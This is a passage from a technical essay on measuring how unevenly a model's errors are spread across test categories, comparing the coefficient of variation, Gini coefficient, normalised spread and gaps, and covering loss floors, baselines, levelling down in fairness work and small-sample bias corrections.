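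Bosmans (2016), in *Consistent comparisons of attainment and shortfall inequality*, thinks it is too demanding to require the same measure for attainments and shortfalls, and allows a matched pair of measures instead. An analyst who prefers the CV of error can compute it from accuracies by dividing their standard deviation by one minus their mean. The two reports then agree, but the analyst still has to decide which CV to start from.

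| Measure | Model A | Model B | More unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV of error | 0.33 | 0.29 | A |
| CV of accuracy | 0.010 | 0.047 | B |
| Standard deviation | 0.010 | 0.040 | B |
| Ordinary average of the two CVs | 0.172 | 0.166 | A |
| Odds ratio | 2.04 | 1.98 | A |
| Normalised spread | 0.059 | 0.115 | B |

### Normalised spread

*Normalised spread* is the standard deviation divided by the largest value it could take, given the mean and the limits of the scale. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the square of an entry is never larger than the entry itself, and the mean of the squares is at most the mean error p. The variance is the mean of the squares minus p², so it is at most p − p², or p(1 − p). It reaches this maximum only if every entry is 0 or 1. Hence

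normalised spread = σ / √[p(1 − p)].

Normalised spread is also the geometric mean of the CV of error and the CV of accuracy, so it is the same whether it is computed from error or from accuracy. In the 20-category example, it is 0.179/0.326, or 0.55, for the new version. It is 0.43 for the model that errs on 2% of the items in 19 categories and 40% in the last. The new version's errors are therefore more uneven by normalised spread, as they are by the absolute measures but not by the CV of error.

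Permanyer and colleagues defend this kind of index by arguing that all maximally unequal distributions should get the same score, just as all perfectly equal ones score 0 whatever their mean. A distribution is maximally unequal when nothing more can pass from a person with less to a person with more. With no upper limit, this happens when one person has all the cake. If ten people share one cake and nobody can have more than half a cake, it happens when two of them have half each, and with two cakes it happens when four of them do. Permanyer and colleagues borrow an analogy from the philosopher Larry Temkin, in which two judges who take a bribe in every case can be equally corrupt even if one of them hears fewer cases.

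A model that fails on every item in one of 20 categories and makes no errors in the rest has a normalised spread of 1. So does a model that fails on every item in ten of the categories and makes no errors in the other ten. The first model has a CV of 4.36 and a standard deviation of 0.22, while the second has a CV of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.50.

The argument isn't conclusive, because these profiles can each be the most unequal for their mean without being equally unequal. Economists and philosophers have defended other answers for a society of well-off and badly-off people. As people move from the badly-off group to the well-off one, one could say that inequality grows because those left behind are more isolated, or that it shrinks because fewer people are badly off. Someone who thinks it is worse for a category to fail when no others do has a reason to prefer the CV.

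Contoyannis and colleagues therefore object to calling indices for limited scales "corrected" versions of the older ones, since each index defines the most unequal society differently. *Implicit value judgments in the measurement of health inequalities* argues more broadly that moral judgements enter through the measurement itself and not only through the interpretation of the result. Public opinion is little help in choosing an index. Contoyannis and colleagues cite a study of incomes in which a third of respondents made choices consistent with a relative measure and a sixth with an absolute one, but they found no such evidence about health.

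The choice of measure can change the apparent trend over time. Permanyer and colleagues examined the share of children who survive to the age of five in 201 countries. The average rose from 0.80 in 1950 to 0.97 in 2015. The standard deviation and the CV fell throughout, but the normalised spread hardly moved until about 1990 and only then declined. The CV of death rates must have risen for much of that time, because it equals the normalised spread multiplied by √[(1 − p)/p], which grew as the average death rate p fell. For hepatitis B vaccination in 152 countries, average coverage rose from 0.04 in 1990 to 0.88 in 2012. The CV fell steadily, the standard deviation rose and then fell, and the normalised spread was stable at first and then fell. Much of the movement in the CV and the standard deviation reflects changes in how much countries could differ given the average.

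*Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships* (Pellett and Valbuena, 2025) shows how a measure of variation that depends on the mean can mislead researchers. Earlier work on birds in Catalonia had found that the number of species rises and then falls as the height of the land becomes more varied. But common measures of variation also change with average height, which itself affects birds. With a measure that removes this dependence, the number of species only rises. Research on compressing models faces the same risk, because compression can raise the average error as well as change its spread. For scales with two limits, Pellett and Valbuena's measure is the square of normalised spread. They add that the limits should come from knowledge of the scale, not from the highest and lowest values in a small sample.

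#### Few categories

With few categories, the mean often rules out a profile made up only of 0s and 1s. Two groups with a mean error of 3% can be no further apart than 0% and 6%, so their standard deviation can be at most 3 points. Model A's standard deviation is a third of that maximum. Model B's maximum is 14 points, and its standard deviation is 29% of that. Relative to these maximums, A is again the more unequal model, and the ratios are exactly the CVs of error.

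Permanyer and colleagues define both versions. The one with p(1 − p) has the advantage of staying the same when every category is listed twice. Geneticists have the same issue with F_ST, a measure of how much populations differ genetically. For a gene with two variants, F_ST equals the square of normalised spread, with the frequency of a variant in place of the error rate. Alcala and Rosenberg (2022), in *Mathematical constraints on FST*, report that with K populations F_ST can reach 1 only if the average frequency is a multiple of 1/K. The software tool *FSTruct* divides F_ST by its maximum for the actual number of groups. In the 20-category example, the same adjustment raises the normalised spread only from 0.55 to 0.58, but with two or three groups an analyst needs to state which maximum the index uses. In psychology, Mestdagh (2017), in *Sidelining the mean*, likewise calculates the largest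 possible variability for a fixed number of measurements.

#### The share of variance that category explains

Normalised spread also has a statistical meaning that requires no moral argument. Score each test item 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Over all the items, the variance of these scores is p(1 − p). It splits exactly into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − p)² + Σ wᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ),

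where wᵢ is the share of the items that belong to category i, and p = Σ wᵢxᵢ. The first sum is the variance between categories, and the second is the average variance within them. Dividing the first sum by the total gives the square of normalised spread, so long as the analyst weights the categories by size. It is the share of the variance in correctness that category explains.

In the 20-category example, with 100 items in each category, this share is 30%. If the last category holds only 1% of the items, the share drops to about 8%, even though the model still gets 90% of that category's items wrong. Weighting every category equally avoids this, but the result describes a test with equal numbers of items in each category, which may differ from the actual test.

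### Losses that cannot reach zero

A language model's usual training loss is *cross-entropy*, roughly the number of bits the model would need to encode each piece of text. Even a perfect model needs some bits, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates this minimum with the uncertainty that remains in the answer once the input is known. A model's cross-entropy is this minimum plus an excess that better training could remove.

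If the new version's 20 entries are excess losses, adding a floor of 1.0 to each gives nineteen categories a loss of 1.08 and one a loss of 1.90. The standard deviation is still 0.179, but the mean rises from 0.121 to 1.121, so the CV drops from 1.48 to 0.16 even though the model is just as bad in the last category as before. A CV of raw cross-entropy therefore depends on how predictable the text is as well as on how evenly the model performs. Error rates have the same problem if some of the test's reference answers are wrong, because a perfect model will then appear to make mistakes.

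Absolute measures also fail when floors differ between categories. If the floor is 0.3 bits for computer code and 0.9 for poetry, a perfect model has a gap of 0.6 bits and a CV of 0.5.

The obvious solution is to subtract each category's floor from its loss, but researchers have to estimate the floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of published models to estimate a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for one body of text. It also tries a floor of 0.638, the lowest loss any of the models achieved, by Kimi-K2-Base. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.682, so its excess loss is 0.089 with the lower floor and 0.044 with the higher one. If that excess were the mean of an error profile and every category had the same floor, using the higher floor instead of the lower one would roughly double the CV.

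The floor also depends on the context the model is given. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* divides the floor into a part that more context would remove and a subjective part that would remain. A floor estimated from short extracts is therefore too high for a model given whole documents.

### Putting different units on one scale

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The average length of a token varies between languages, so converting loss per token to loss per byte multiplies each language's loss by a different number. As with the mixed units of the weather profile, a relative measure doesn't cancel out these differences.

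Dividing each error by its do-nothing baseline removes the units. The European weather centre's temperature error becomes 0.58 of the error from using the weekly average, and its rainfall error becomes 1.12. A value of 1 then means the same thing everywhere, namely that the forecast is no better than the default. The result does depend on the default. Floors distort it as well, since a perfect model would score 0.9 in a category with a floor of 0.9 and a baseline of 1.0, and a reader could easily take the category for a lost one. Where the floor is known, a better score is

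(loss − floor) / (baseline − floor).

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescales benchmark scores between two reference points in a similar way, but its developers raised the upper reference as stronger models appeared. They warn that combined scores are comparable only when they use the same set of references. Moving the reference on one benchmark stretches or shrinks the scores in that category alone, which can change the measured spread.

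A second model can replace the baseline. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn from wearable-device data, scores each model by its improvement over a reference. It tried three references for each type of task, ranging from a simple average to trained models, and the best model and the top three stayed the same. This suggests that the choice of reference has little effect on which model ranks best overall, but it can still change which category looks worst. If a model errs on 2% and 4% of the items in two categories, and a reference model errs on 1% and 4%, the ratios are 2 and 1. Against a reference that errs on 2% in both, they are 1 and 2. Ratios also exaggerate small errors, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% counts for more than a rise from 20% to 60%. The most serious problem is that when both models fail in a category, the ratio there is about 1, which hides the failure.

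Subtracting the reference model's loss cancels any floor the two models share, even if its value is unknown. The losses must already be in the same unit, though, because subtraction cannot make degrees comparable with millimetres. The differences can also be negative, which makes any measure that divides by the mean unreliable. For example, if a new model's losses in four categories change by +0.30, −0.10, −0.10 and −0.08, the mean change is 0.005 and the CV is 34. If the last change were −0.12 instead, the mean would be −0.005 and the CV −35. The standard deviation and the largest increase remain usable.

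*TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science competitions with different scoring rules, uses *min-max scaling*. For each competition and time limit, the best model gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others get proportional scores in between. A model's score therefore depends on which other models took part. If two models have error rates of 2.0% and 2.1%, the second scores 0, but adding a third model with an error rate of 3.0% raises the second one's score to 0.9. Even if every model does very badly in a category, the best of them still scores 1 there.

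A statistical model can also estimate the scale. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes the framework behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from the available scores. A score far below what a model's estimated capability predicts would then suggest that the model is weak in that category. But if nearly all models were weak in a category, the category would look difficult instead.

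Every method has a weakness, so it makes sense to check whether a conclusion holds under more than one. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, repeats its calculations with seven ways of rescaling its data, including min-max scaling and fixed limits. Another option is to keep the original units. In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*, Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 22 sets of tasks and encouraged measures suited to each task. They did not aim to produce a single average or pick a winner.

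The table matches measures to the kinds of loss above.

| Kind of loss | Suitable measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates, when extra failures matter | Worst-group gap or standard deviation | Little room to vary when the mean is near 0 or 1 |
| Error rates, when proportions matter | CV or Gini coefficient of the errors | Accuracies can reverse the ranking |
| Error rates with different means, when error and accuracy should count alike | Normalised spread | With few categories, the choice of maximum can reverse the ranking |
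| Losses in one unit with a true zero and no upper limit | CV or Gini coefficient; standard deviation for absolute differences | Normalised spread has no fixed maximum to use |
| Cross-entropy with known floors | CV or standard deviation after subtracting each floor | A small mistake in the floor can change the CV a great deal |
| Cross-entropy with unknown floors | Standard deviation and largest increase, after subtracting a reference model's loss on the same text | Shows only differences from the reference model |
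| Losses in different units | Gap or standard deviation after dividing by the do-nothing baseline, with floors subtracted if known | The result depends on the default answer |

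## How each measure responds when a category is abandoned

The simplest error profile with an abandoned category has only two levels. Let a share q of equally weighted categories have an error of c, and let the rest have a lower error of b. The new version in the 20-category example fits this pattern, with q = 0.05, c = 0.90 and b = 0.08. The mean is

μ = qc + (1 − q)b = b + q(c − b).

The categories with the high error lie (1 − q)(c − b) above the mean, and the others lie q(c − b) below it. Averaging the squares of these distances gives a variance of q(1 − q)(c − b)², so

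CV = (c − b) √[q(1 − q)] / μ.

For the Gini coefficient, draw two categories at random. The chance that one has the high error and the other the low error is 2q(1 − q), and they then differ by c − b. Dividing the average difference by twice the mean gives

Gini = q(1 − q)(c − b) / μ.

The gap is c − b. For the new version these formulas give 1.48, 0.322 and 0.82, as before.

If the other categories have no errors at all, b is 0 and the mean is qc. The c then cancels out of both relative measures:

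CV = √[(1 − q)/q], Gini = 1 − q, gap = c.

If the failed categories all have the same error and the rest have none, the CV and the Gini coefficient depend only on how many categories fail, and the gap depends only on how large their error is. With one failed category in 20, the CV is 4.36 whether that category's error is 0.1% or 90%. When half the categories fail, the CV is 1, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured 0.999 in their network that ignored half its inputs.

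In the table, c is 0.90. At every share below 100%, the gap is 0.90 if the remaining categories have no errors and 0.82 if they have errors on 8% of items. At 100%, the gap is 0.

| Share of categories lost | CV, b = 0 | Gini, b = 0 | Mean, b = 0.08 | CV, b = 0.08 | Gini, b = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 0.999 | 0.081 | 0.32 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 0.99 | 0.088 | 0.93 | 0.092 |
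| 5% | 4.36 | 0.95 | 0.121 | 1.48 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.162 | 1.52 | 0.46 |
| 25% | 1.73 | 0.75 | 0.285 | 1.25 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.490 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 75% | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.695 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.818 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

With b at 0, both relative measures, the CV and the Gini coefficient, fall with each loss after the first. Sheng and colleagues prove a similar result for their PQ index, which is highest when exactly one entry of the profile isn't zero. With b at 0.08, the measures rise at first and then fall, because each loss also raises the mean they divide by. The CV peaks when the share of categories lost is b/(b + c), about 8%, and the Gini coefficient peaks when it is √b/(√b + √c), about 23%. In the 20-category example, losing the third category lowers the CV from 1.52 to 1.44, and losing the sixth lowers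 the Gini coefficient from 0.54 to 0.53.

Two very different models can therefore have the same CV. With 1,000 categories, the CV is 0.32 whether the model has abandoned one category or 888.

### One category in a thousand

Suppose a model errs on 8% of the items in each of 1,000 categories, and an update raises the error rate in one of them to 90%. The mean rises from 8.00% to 8.08%. The gap rises from 0 to 0.82 and the CV from 0 to 0.32, but the Gini coefficient rises only to 0.01.

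The Gini coefficient is so low because it averages over pairs. Of the million ways to draw two categories, only 1,998 include the bad one and a good one, so a difference of 0.82 shrinks to an average of 0.0016. *Measuring inequality in society-oriented Lotka–Volterra-type kinetic equations* (2025) explains that the Gini coefficient and the CV both average the difference between two random members, relative to the mean, but the Gini coefficient uses the L¹ norm and the CV uses the L² norm. This means the CV squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. If only one pair in 500 differs, ordinary averaging divides the difference by 500, but the CV's method divides it by only about 22. The gap involves no averaging, so the number of good categories doesn't affect it.

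Real profiles are never this flat. If the other 999 error rates are spread evenly between 5% and 11%, abandoning the category raises the Gini coefficient from about 0.125 to 0.134, which a tester could easily attribute to chance. The CV rises from 0.22 to 0.39.

Inoua (2021), in *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure*, makes a similar criticism of the Gini coefficient for incomes and attributes the problem to the dependence on rank that Schwartz and Winship described. For example, a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, which has such large extremes that its variance is infinite, has the same Gini coefficient (0.5) as any exponential distribution, whose extremes are mild. Inoua proposes dividing the variance by the mean of the squares instead. This equals one minus Jain's index, so it ranks models in the same order as the CV. Its value in the test with 1,000 categories is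 0.093.

The Gini coefficient responds weakly when one category out of 1,000 has an error rate of 90%. That can help if the rate comes from a mislabeled test file, and Inoua accepts that a measure should resist extreme values when they may be mistakes in the data. But someone looking for abandoned categories wants to see the rate and then check the file.

### Blind spots

If a model errs on 90% of the items in every category, the gap, the standard deviation, the CV and the Gini coefficient are all 0. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes an exam on which all the students deserve a B. If the teacher gives them all a D, the grades still pass a test for equality. If the teacher gives a C to every member of one small group and a B to everyone else, the variance across students may be too small to raise suspicion.

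A system that refuses everyone is also perfectly even in several respects. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* points out that demographic parity, which requires the same rate of favorable decisions in each group, holds whether a system accepts everyone or no one. A lender that refuses every applicant wrongly refuses 100% of the creditworthy applicants in every group. Its overall error rate can still vary between groups, since some may have a larger share of creditworthy applicants than others.

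When a condition is rare, a program that never predicts it has error rates that vary little between groups. If 0.5% of the people in one group and 0.8% in another will develop a cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" has error rates of 0.5% and 0.8%. The mean error, the worst error and the gap between groups all look excellent, even though the program misses every cancer.

Suppose the next update to the 20-category model repairs the abandoned category but breaks another one just as badly. Nineteen categories still have an error rate of 8% and one has a rate of 90%, so the mean, the worst error and every measure of spread stay the same, even though the error rate for users of the newly broken category has risen from 8% to 90%.

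The worst-group error and the gap ignore the categories between the best and the worst. If a model has always erred on 90% of the items in one very hard category, it can abandon most of the others, with error rates there rising to 90%, without changing either measure.

Merging categories also hides losses. Suppose a model makes 5, 5 and 10 errors on three groups. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) uses the corrected form of the Gini coefficient, which is 0.25 for these counts. If a tester merges the two groups with 5 errors each, the counts become 10 and 10 and the coefficient drops to 0.

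Those are counts of errors, which add up when groups merge. Error rates are averaged instead, so merging groups hides a high rate among low ones. If the 20 categories are languages and the tester reports results only for the two families of ten they belong to, the new version's error rates are 8% and 16.2%. The gap shrinks from 82 points to 8.2, and the CV falls from 1.48 to 0.34.

A category that nobody listed has no entry, so it cannot affect any of these numbers. If a speech recogniser fails for speakers of a dialect that no one recorded, its profile is the same as if the dialect did not exist.

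### Levelling down

A model's errors can become more evenly spread because its best categories get worse. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and it is the basis of a well-known objection to valuing equality for its own sake. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) imagines a natural disaster that leaves the better-off as badly off as everyone else. If inequality is bad in itself, the disaster is in one way a change for the better, even though it helps nobody. By the same reasoning, blinding everyone who can see would be in one way an improvement, even if it did not benefit the blind, and many people find this absurd.

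Most egalitarians also care how well off people are, so they can reply that the disaster made things worse overall. Parfit thinks this isn't enough, because the objection is that nothing about levelling down is good. Parfit (2012) later adds that we should reject a moral theory that is wrong about which facts can make an outcome better or worse, even if it gets the overall verdict right.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that levelling down is in one way good. Temkin traces the objection's appeal to the assumption that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. A counterexample is a world where wicked people live better than saints. Many would say that this is in one way worse than a world where the wicked get what they deserve, although it is worse for nobody. Without the assumption, an egalitarian can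 say that it is unfair for some people to be blind while others can see, and still refuse to blind anyone, because equality is not all that matters.

This disagreement matters less than it might seem when choosing between models. Temkin's view gives no reason to prefer a model that gets 90% of items wrong in every category to one that does so in only one category. It supports reporting a measure of spread alongside other numbers, but not choosing a model by its spread alone.

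*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* argues that machine-learning researchers have slipped into closing gaps between groups by making the better-off group worse off. Its main example is a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more of the future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can have the model label more of its uncertain cases among Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. At some point, a further gain would reduce accuracy too much, and the only way left to close the gap is to miss more cancers among white patients. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model catches 70% of the cancers in Black patients and 90% in white patients. Raising the rate for Black patients to 78% cuts the gap from 20 points to 12. Then lowering the rate for white patients to 78% closes the gap but doesn't help any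 patients.

Levelling down happens because developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets a fairness condition. Changing the least certain decisions in both groups reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate way to make the groups equal is to raise one and lower the other. The paper ran sample code from two fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. It also cites computer vision research in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by reducing the average share of positive cases found in every group. Reporting only the gap doesn't show which groups' results got worse.

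The paper allows that levelling down is sometimes justified. A college that has long spent heavily on men's sports may have to cut that spending to fund women's sports fairly. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the courts settled whether same-sex couples could marry, to press for their right to do so. Cancer screening differs from both cases because finding one patient's cancer takes nothing away from another patient. The paper proposes requiring a minimum level of performance for every group, which developers can meet only by improving performance for the groups below it.

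### A false alarm

The CV and the Gini coefficient can be almost the same whether or not a model has abandoned any categories. Suppose one model errs on 0.1% of the items in ten categories and 1% in ten others. Its mean error rate is 0.55% and the standard deviation is 0.45%, so its CV is 0.82. Its Gini coefficient is 0.41. A second model errs on 8% of the items in half its categories and has abandoned the other half, where it errs on 90%. Its CV is 0.84 and its Gini coefficient is 0.42, although even its best categories have a higher error rate than the first model's worst.

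The relative measures give similar values for the two models because the high errors are about ten times the low ones in both. The gap separates the models easily, at 0.9 points against 82, and so does normalised spread, at 0.06 against 0.82. Sheng and colleagues would count this against the gap, since they worry that it overlooks small differences that are large in proportion. Their concern is justified if each error is serious. A tenfold difference in the rate of wrongful arrests is unfair even if both rates are low, but it doesn't mean that the system has stopped working for anyone.

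Adding easy categories to a test can also cause a false alarm, because some measures rise even though the model hasn't changed. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) lists properties for measures of how concentrated a set of numbers is. One of these properties, called "Babies", requires the measure to rise when someone adds a zero to the set. The CV and the Gini coefficient both have this property. If a tester adds 20 error-free categories to the new version's 20, the CV rises from 1.48 to 2.32 and the Gini coefficient from 0.32 to 0.66.

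### A check in five steps

No single number handles all of these cases, but five simple ones handle most of them. The tester first has to fix the list of categories, as finely divided as the data allow, and then reports:

1. The mean error.
2. A relative measure of spread, here the CV.
3. The name and error of the worst category.
4. The change in every category's error from a reference model, such as the previous version.
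5. The number and names of the categories near their do-nothing baselines.

Some of the steps need a decision in advance. A single category may score worst by chance, especially with few items. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* addresses the same problem with individuals and suggests averaging over the worst-off 5%, which a tester with hundreds of categories could also do. The last step needs a threshold for "near", which in the table below means an error of at least 90% of the baseline, or 81% when the baseline is 90%. It matters which categories are near the baseline as well as how many. The same paper describes a hypothetical society in which 95% of people reach an acceptable minimum but everyone below it belongs to one group.

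The table shows the results of the check for the 20-category example and the other cases above. The reference model is the old version in every row except the one where the failure moves, which uses the new version as the reference.

| Model | Mean | CV | Worst category | Largest rise | Near baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 13% everywhere | 13.0% | 0 | 13% | – | 0 |
| New version | 12.1% | 1.48 | 90% | 77 points | 1 |
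| 8% in half, 90% in half | 49.0% | 0.84 | 90% | 77 points | 10 |
| 90% everywhere | 90.0% | 0 | 90% | 77 points | 20 |
| 0.1% in half, 1% in half | 0.55% | 0.82 | 1% | none | 0 |
| Failure moves to another category | 12.1% | 1.48 | 90% | 82 points | 1 |
| New version, merged into two families | 12.1% | 0.34 | 16.2% | 3.2 points | 0 |

For the new version, the mean improves, but every other step shows a problem. When the model fails everywhere, the CV is 0, but the mean shows the failure. When the failure moves to another category, only the list of changes shows the new loss directly, although a reader could also notice it by comparing the names of the worst categories. If the reference model never learned a category either, the change there is zero, and the tester has to rely on the comparison with the baseline. That comparison misses a category whose error rises from 13% to 60%, which the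 list of changes does show.

The measures barely flag the merged profile. Its largest rise in error is 3.2 points, which seems acceptable in exchange for a 5-point improvement in the other family, and no category is near its baseline. A finer list of categories would fix this.

The CV flags no failure in this table that the other steps miss, and it wrongly flags the model with errors of 0.1% and 1%. It is more useful for describing the pattern of errors. Suppose one model errs on 40% of the items in one category and 4% in the other 19, while another errs on 40% in two categories and 2% in the other 18. Both have a mean of 5.8%, a worst category at 40% and no category near the baseline, but the CV is 1.35 with one weak category and 1.97 with two.

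## Simulations of small samples and many groups

The old version in the 20-category example errs on 13% of the items in every category, so its errors are perfectly even. A tester with 100 items per category would still see uneven results, because by chance the model would get nine or ten items wrong in some categories and 16 or 17 in others. On average, the measured CV would be about 0.26 and the worst-group gap 12 or 13 points, although the true value of both is zero. Chance highs and lows roughly cancel in the mean error, but both add to the spread.

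### How much chance adds

Let K be the number of categories, and let n now stand for the number of test items in each. The measured error Yₖ of a category is its true error μₖ plus a chance deviation, which averages zero and has variance σₖ². For any two categories, the expected squared difference is

E[(Yᵢ − Yⱼ)²] = (μᵢ − μⱼ)² + σᵢ² + σⱼ².

The variance, in the form that divides by K − 1, is half the average squared difference over all pairs. Each category belongs to the same number of pairs, so

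expected measured variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ σₖ².

For an error rate, σₖ² is μₖ(1 − μₖ)/n, so doubling the number of items halves the excess. The derivation requires a score that is unbiased for any n, as an error rate is. Some other classification scores shift with group size, a problem that *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) examines.

Lum and colleagues derive the same formula and then test six measures by simulation: the worst-group gap, the max/min ratio, the largest and the average distance from the mean, the variance, and generalised entropy. They divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups and spaced the groups' true accuracies evenly between a lower bound and 90%. Over 1,000 repetitions, all six measures were too high on average. The excess grew with the number of groups because each group shrank, from 1,000 people to 33. If every group's true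 accuracy is 90%, chance alone gives the groups' measured accuracies a standard deviation of about 1 point with 5 groups and about 5 points with 150.

A developer who compares 15 age groups with 40 languages could therefore conclude that a model is more uneven across languages even when the true spread is the same. Lum and colleagues worry that developers will then give up accuracy to fix a disparity that is small or doesn't exist.

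### Correcting the variance, once and twice

Since the formula gives the size of the excess, a tester can remove it by estimating each category's sampling variance and subtracting the average from the measured variance. If the corrected variance is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero. William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and it later became popular for combining the results of separate studies.

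The simulations applied the corrected variance to 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and their true accuracies were either all 80% or evenly spaced from 10% to 90%. With 50 people per group and equal accuracies, the uncorrected variance averages 0.0032 when the true variance is zero. With unequal accuracies, it averages about 0.059 when the true variance is 0.055. The corrected estimates were centred on the true variance in all four cases.

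The correction failed when they used it with the *bootstrap*, a common way to put an interval around an estimate. The bootstrap imitates a repeat of the test by drawing n people at random from the n in each group, allowing the same person to come up more than once. After many such draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. But chance now enters twice. The measured accuracy strays from the true one, and the resampled accuracy strays from the measured one. The total variance of a resampled accuracy is

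2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²,

which is nearly double the original sampling variance. For an accuracy of 80% and 50 people it is 0.0063. The single correction removes only about half of that, so Lum and colleagues propose a *double-corrected* variance, which subtracts all of it from each resampled result.

A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions. The table shows how often each kind of interval contained it in 1,000 repetitions.

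| Group sizes | True accuracies | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Lum and colleagues also trained a model on the Adult data, records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured how much the model's results varied across five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations. The correction mattered most for the true positive rate, the share of actual high earners whom the model identified. This rate clearly differed by race and by age according to the uncorrected intervals, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, and only the high earners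 among them counted towards the rate.

But an interval that includes zero doesn't show that the groups are equal. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that a clean audit may only mean that a group was too small for the test to detect a gap. They simulated patients with 16 diseases and divided them in 15 ways, such as by income or insurance. The size of a gap correlated only moderately with how often it reached statistical significance (rank correlation 0.56). Dividing each gap by the smallest one the test could reliably detect raised the correlation to 0.78. Auditors who find no significant gap should therefore also report the smallest gap their test could reliably detect.

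### The CV that chance alone produces

Suppose all categories share the same true error p, with n items in each. The standard deviation from chance is √[p(1 − p)/n], and dividing by the mean gives

CV from chance ≈ √[(1 − p)/(np)].

At an error rate of 5%, the CV is 0.62 with 50 items per category and 0.10 with 2,000. When errors are rare, the CV is roughly one over the square root of np, the expected number of errors in a category. With 50 items, a 5% error rate produces only two or three errors per category.

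A better model will therefore look more uneven by CV on the same test. If the old version's error rate fell from 13% to 1% in every category, the CV from chance with 100 items per category would rise from 0.26 to about 1. Normalised spread avoids this problem because the part due to chance is about 1/√n at any error rate, which is 0.10 in both cases.

A rough correction for sampling noise is to subtract the square of the CV that noise alone would produce from the square of the measured CV, then take the square root. With a mean error of 5% and 50 items per group, noise alone gives a CV of about 0.62, so if the measured CV is 0.70, the true CV is about √(0.70² − 0.62²), or 0.33.

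### Twenty items are enough to find a lost category

Suppose a tester has only 20 items for a category whose error rises from 10% to 90%. The expected number of errors goes from 2 to 18. If the tester calls a category lost when the model gets more than half the items wrong, the chance of a false alarm at a true error of 10% is less than one in a million, and the chance of missing the loss at 90% is about seven in a million. Even with 1,000 categories, a false alarm would be very unlikely.

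A rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% adds one error in 20 items, which could easily be luck. To detect that rise four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need more than 300 items in that category. Chance therefore makes it much harder to compare moderately uneven models than to find total failures.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual standard error formula gives zero when a model gets every item right or every item wrong, so the interval shrinks to a single point. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. If the model gets all 20 items wrong, both put the true error rate between about 84% and 100%. In their simulations, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 items. Many tests have far fewer. FrontierMath, a benchmark of about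 300 hard mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

Eighteen errors out of 20 give a Wilson interval of 70% to 97% for the error rate. This interval shows that something has gone badly wrong, but not whether the error rate has reached a do-nothing baseline of 90%.

### Small samples and the Gini coefficient

Chance raises the Gini coefficient too. Vila and Saulo (2025), in *On the bias of the Gini estimator*, work with counts that follow a Poisson distribution, which describes rare errors well. If every category has the same expected number of errors λ, the Gini coefficient of the counts is

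G = e^(−2λ) [I₀(2λ) + I₁(2λ)],

where I₀ and I₁ are standard functions called modified Bessel functions. With 2.5 expected errors per category, G is about 0.35, and with 100 it is about 0.06, although the true inequality is zero in both cases.

The n/(n − 1) correction adjusts for having too few categories, so it doesn't remove the noise within each one. Vila and Saulo show that the corrected coefficient is biased even for the counts, but by their formula the bias is only about 1% with 20 categories and 2.5 expected errors. The coefficient therefore accurately measures how unequal the counts are, but not how unequal the underlying error rates are, which is what we want to know. *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?* (2019) deals with the same problem in crime statistics, where most people suffer no crime in a given year. It recommends modelling the rate at which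 each person suffers crime and then computing the Gini coefficient of those rates.

Having few categories usually lowers measured inequality instead. For most measures the direction of the bias depends on the distribution, as De Nicolò and colleagues explain, but the mean log deviation is always biased downward. For the entropy and Atkinson families, the bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of categories. However, *Bias in Gini coefficient estimation for gamma mixture populations* (2025) finds that even the corrected Gini coefficient is biased upward when the population mixes several different distributions, as a profile of good and bad categories might. These biases matter only when the tested categories are a sample of those of interest, such as 20 languages standing in for 200.

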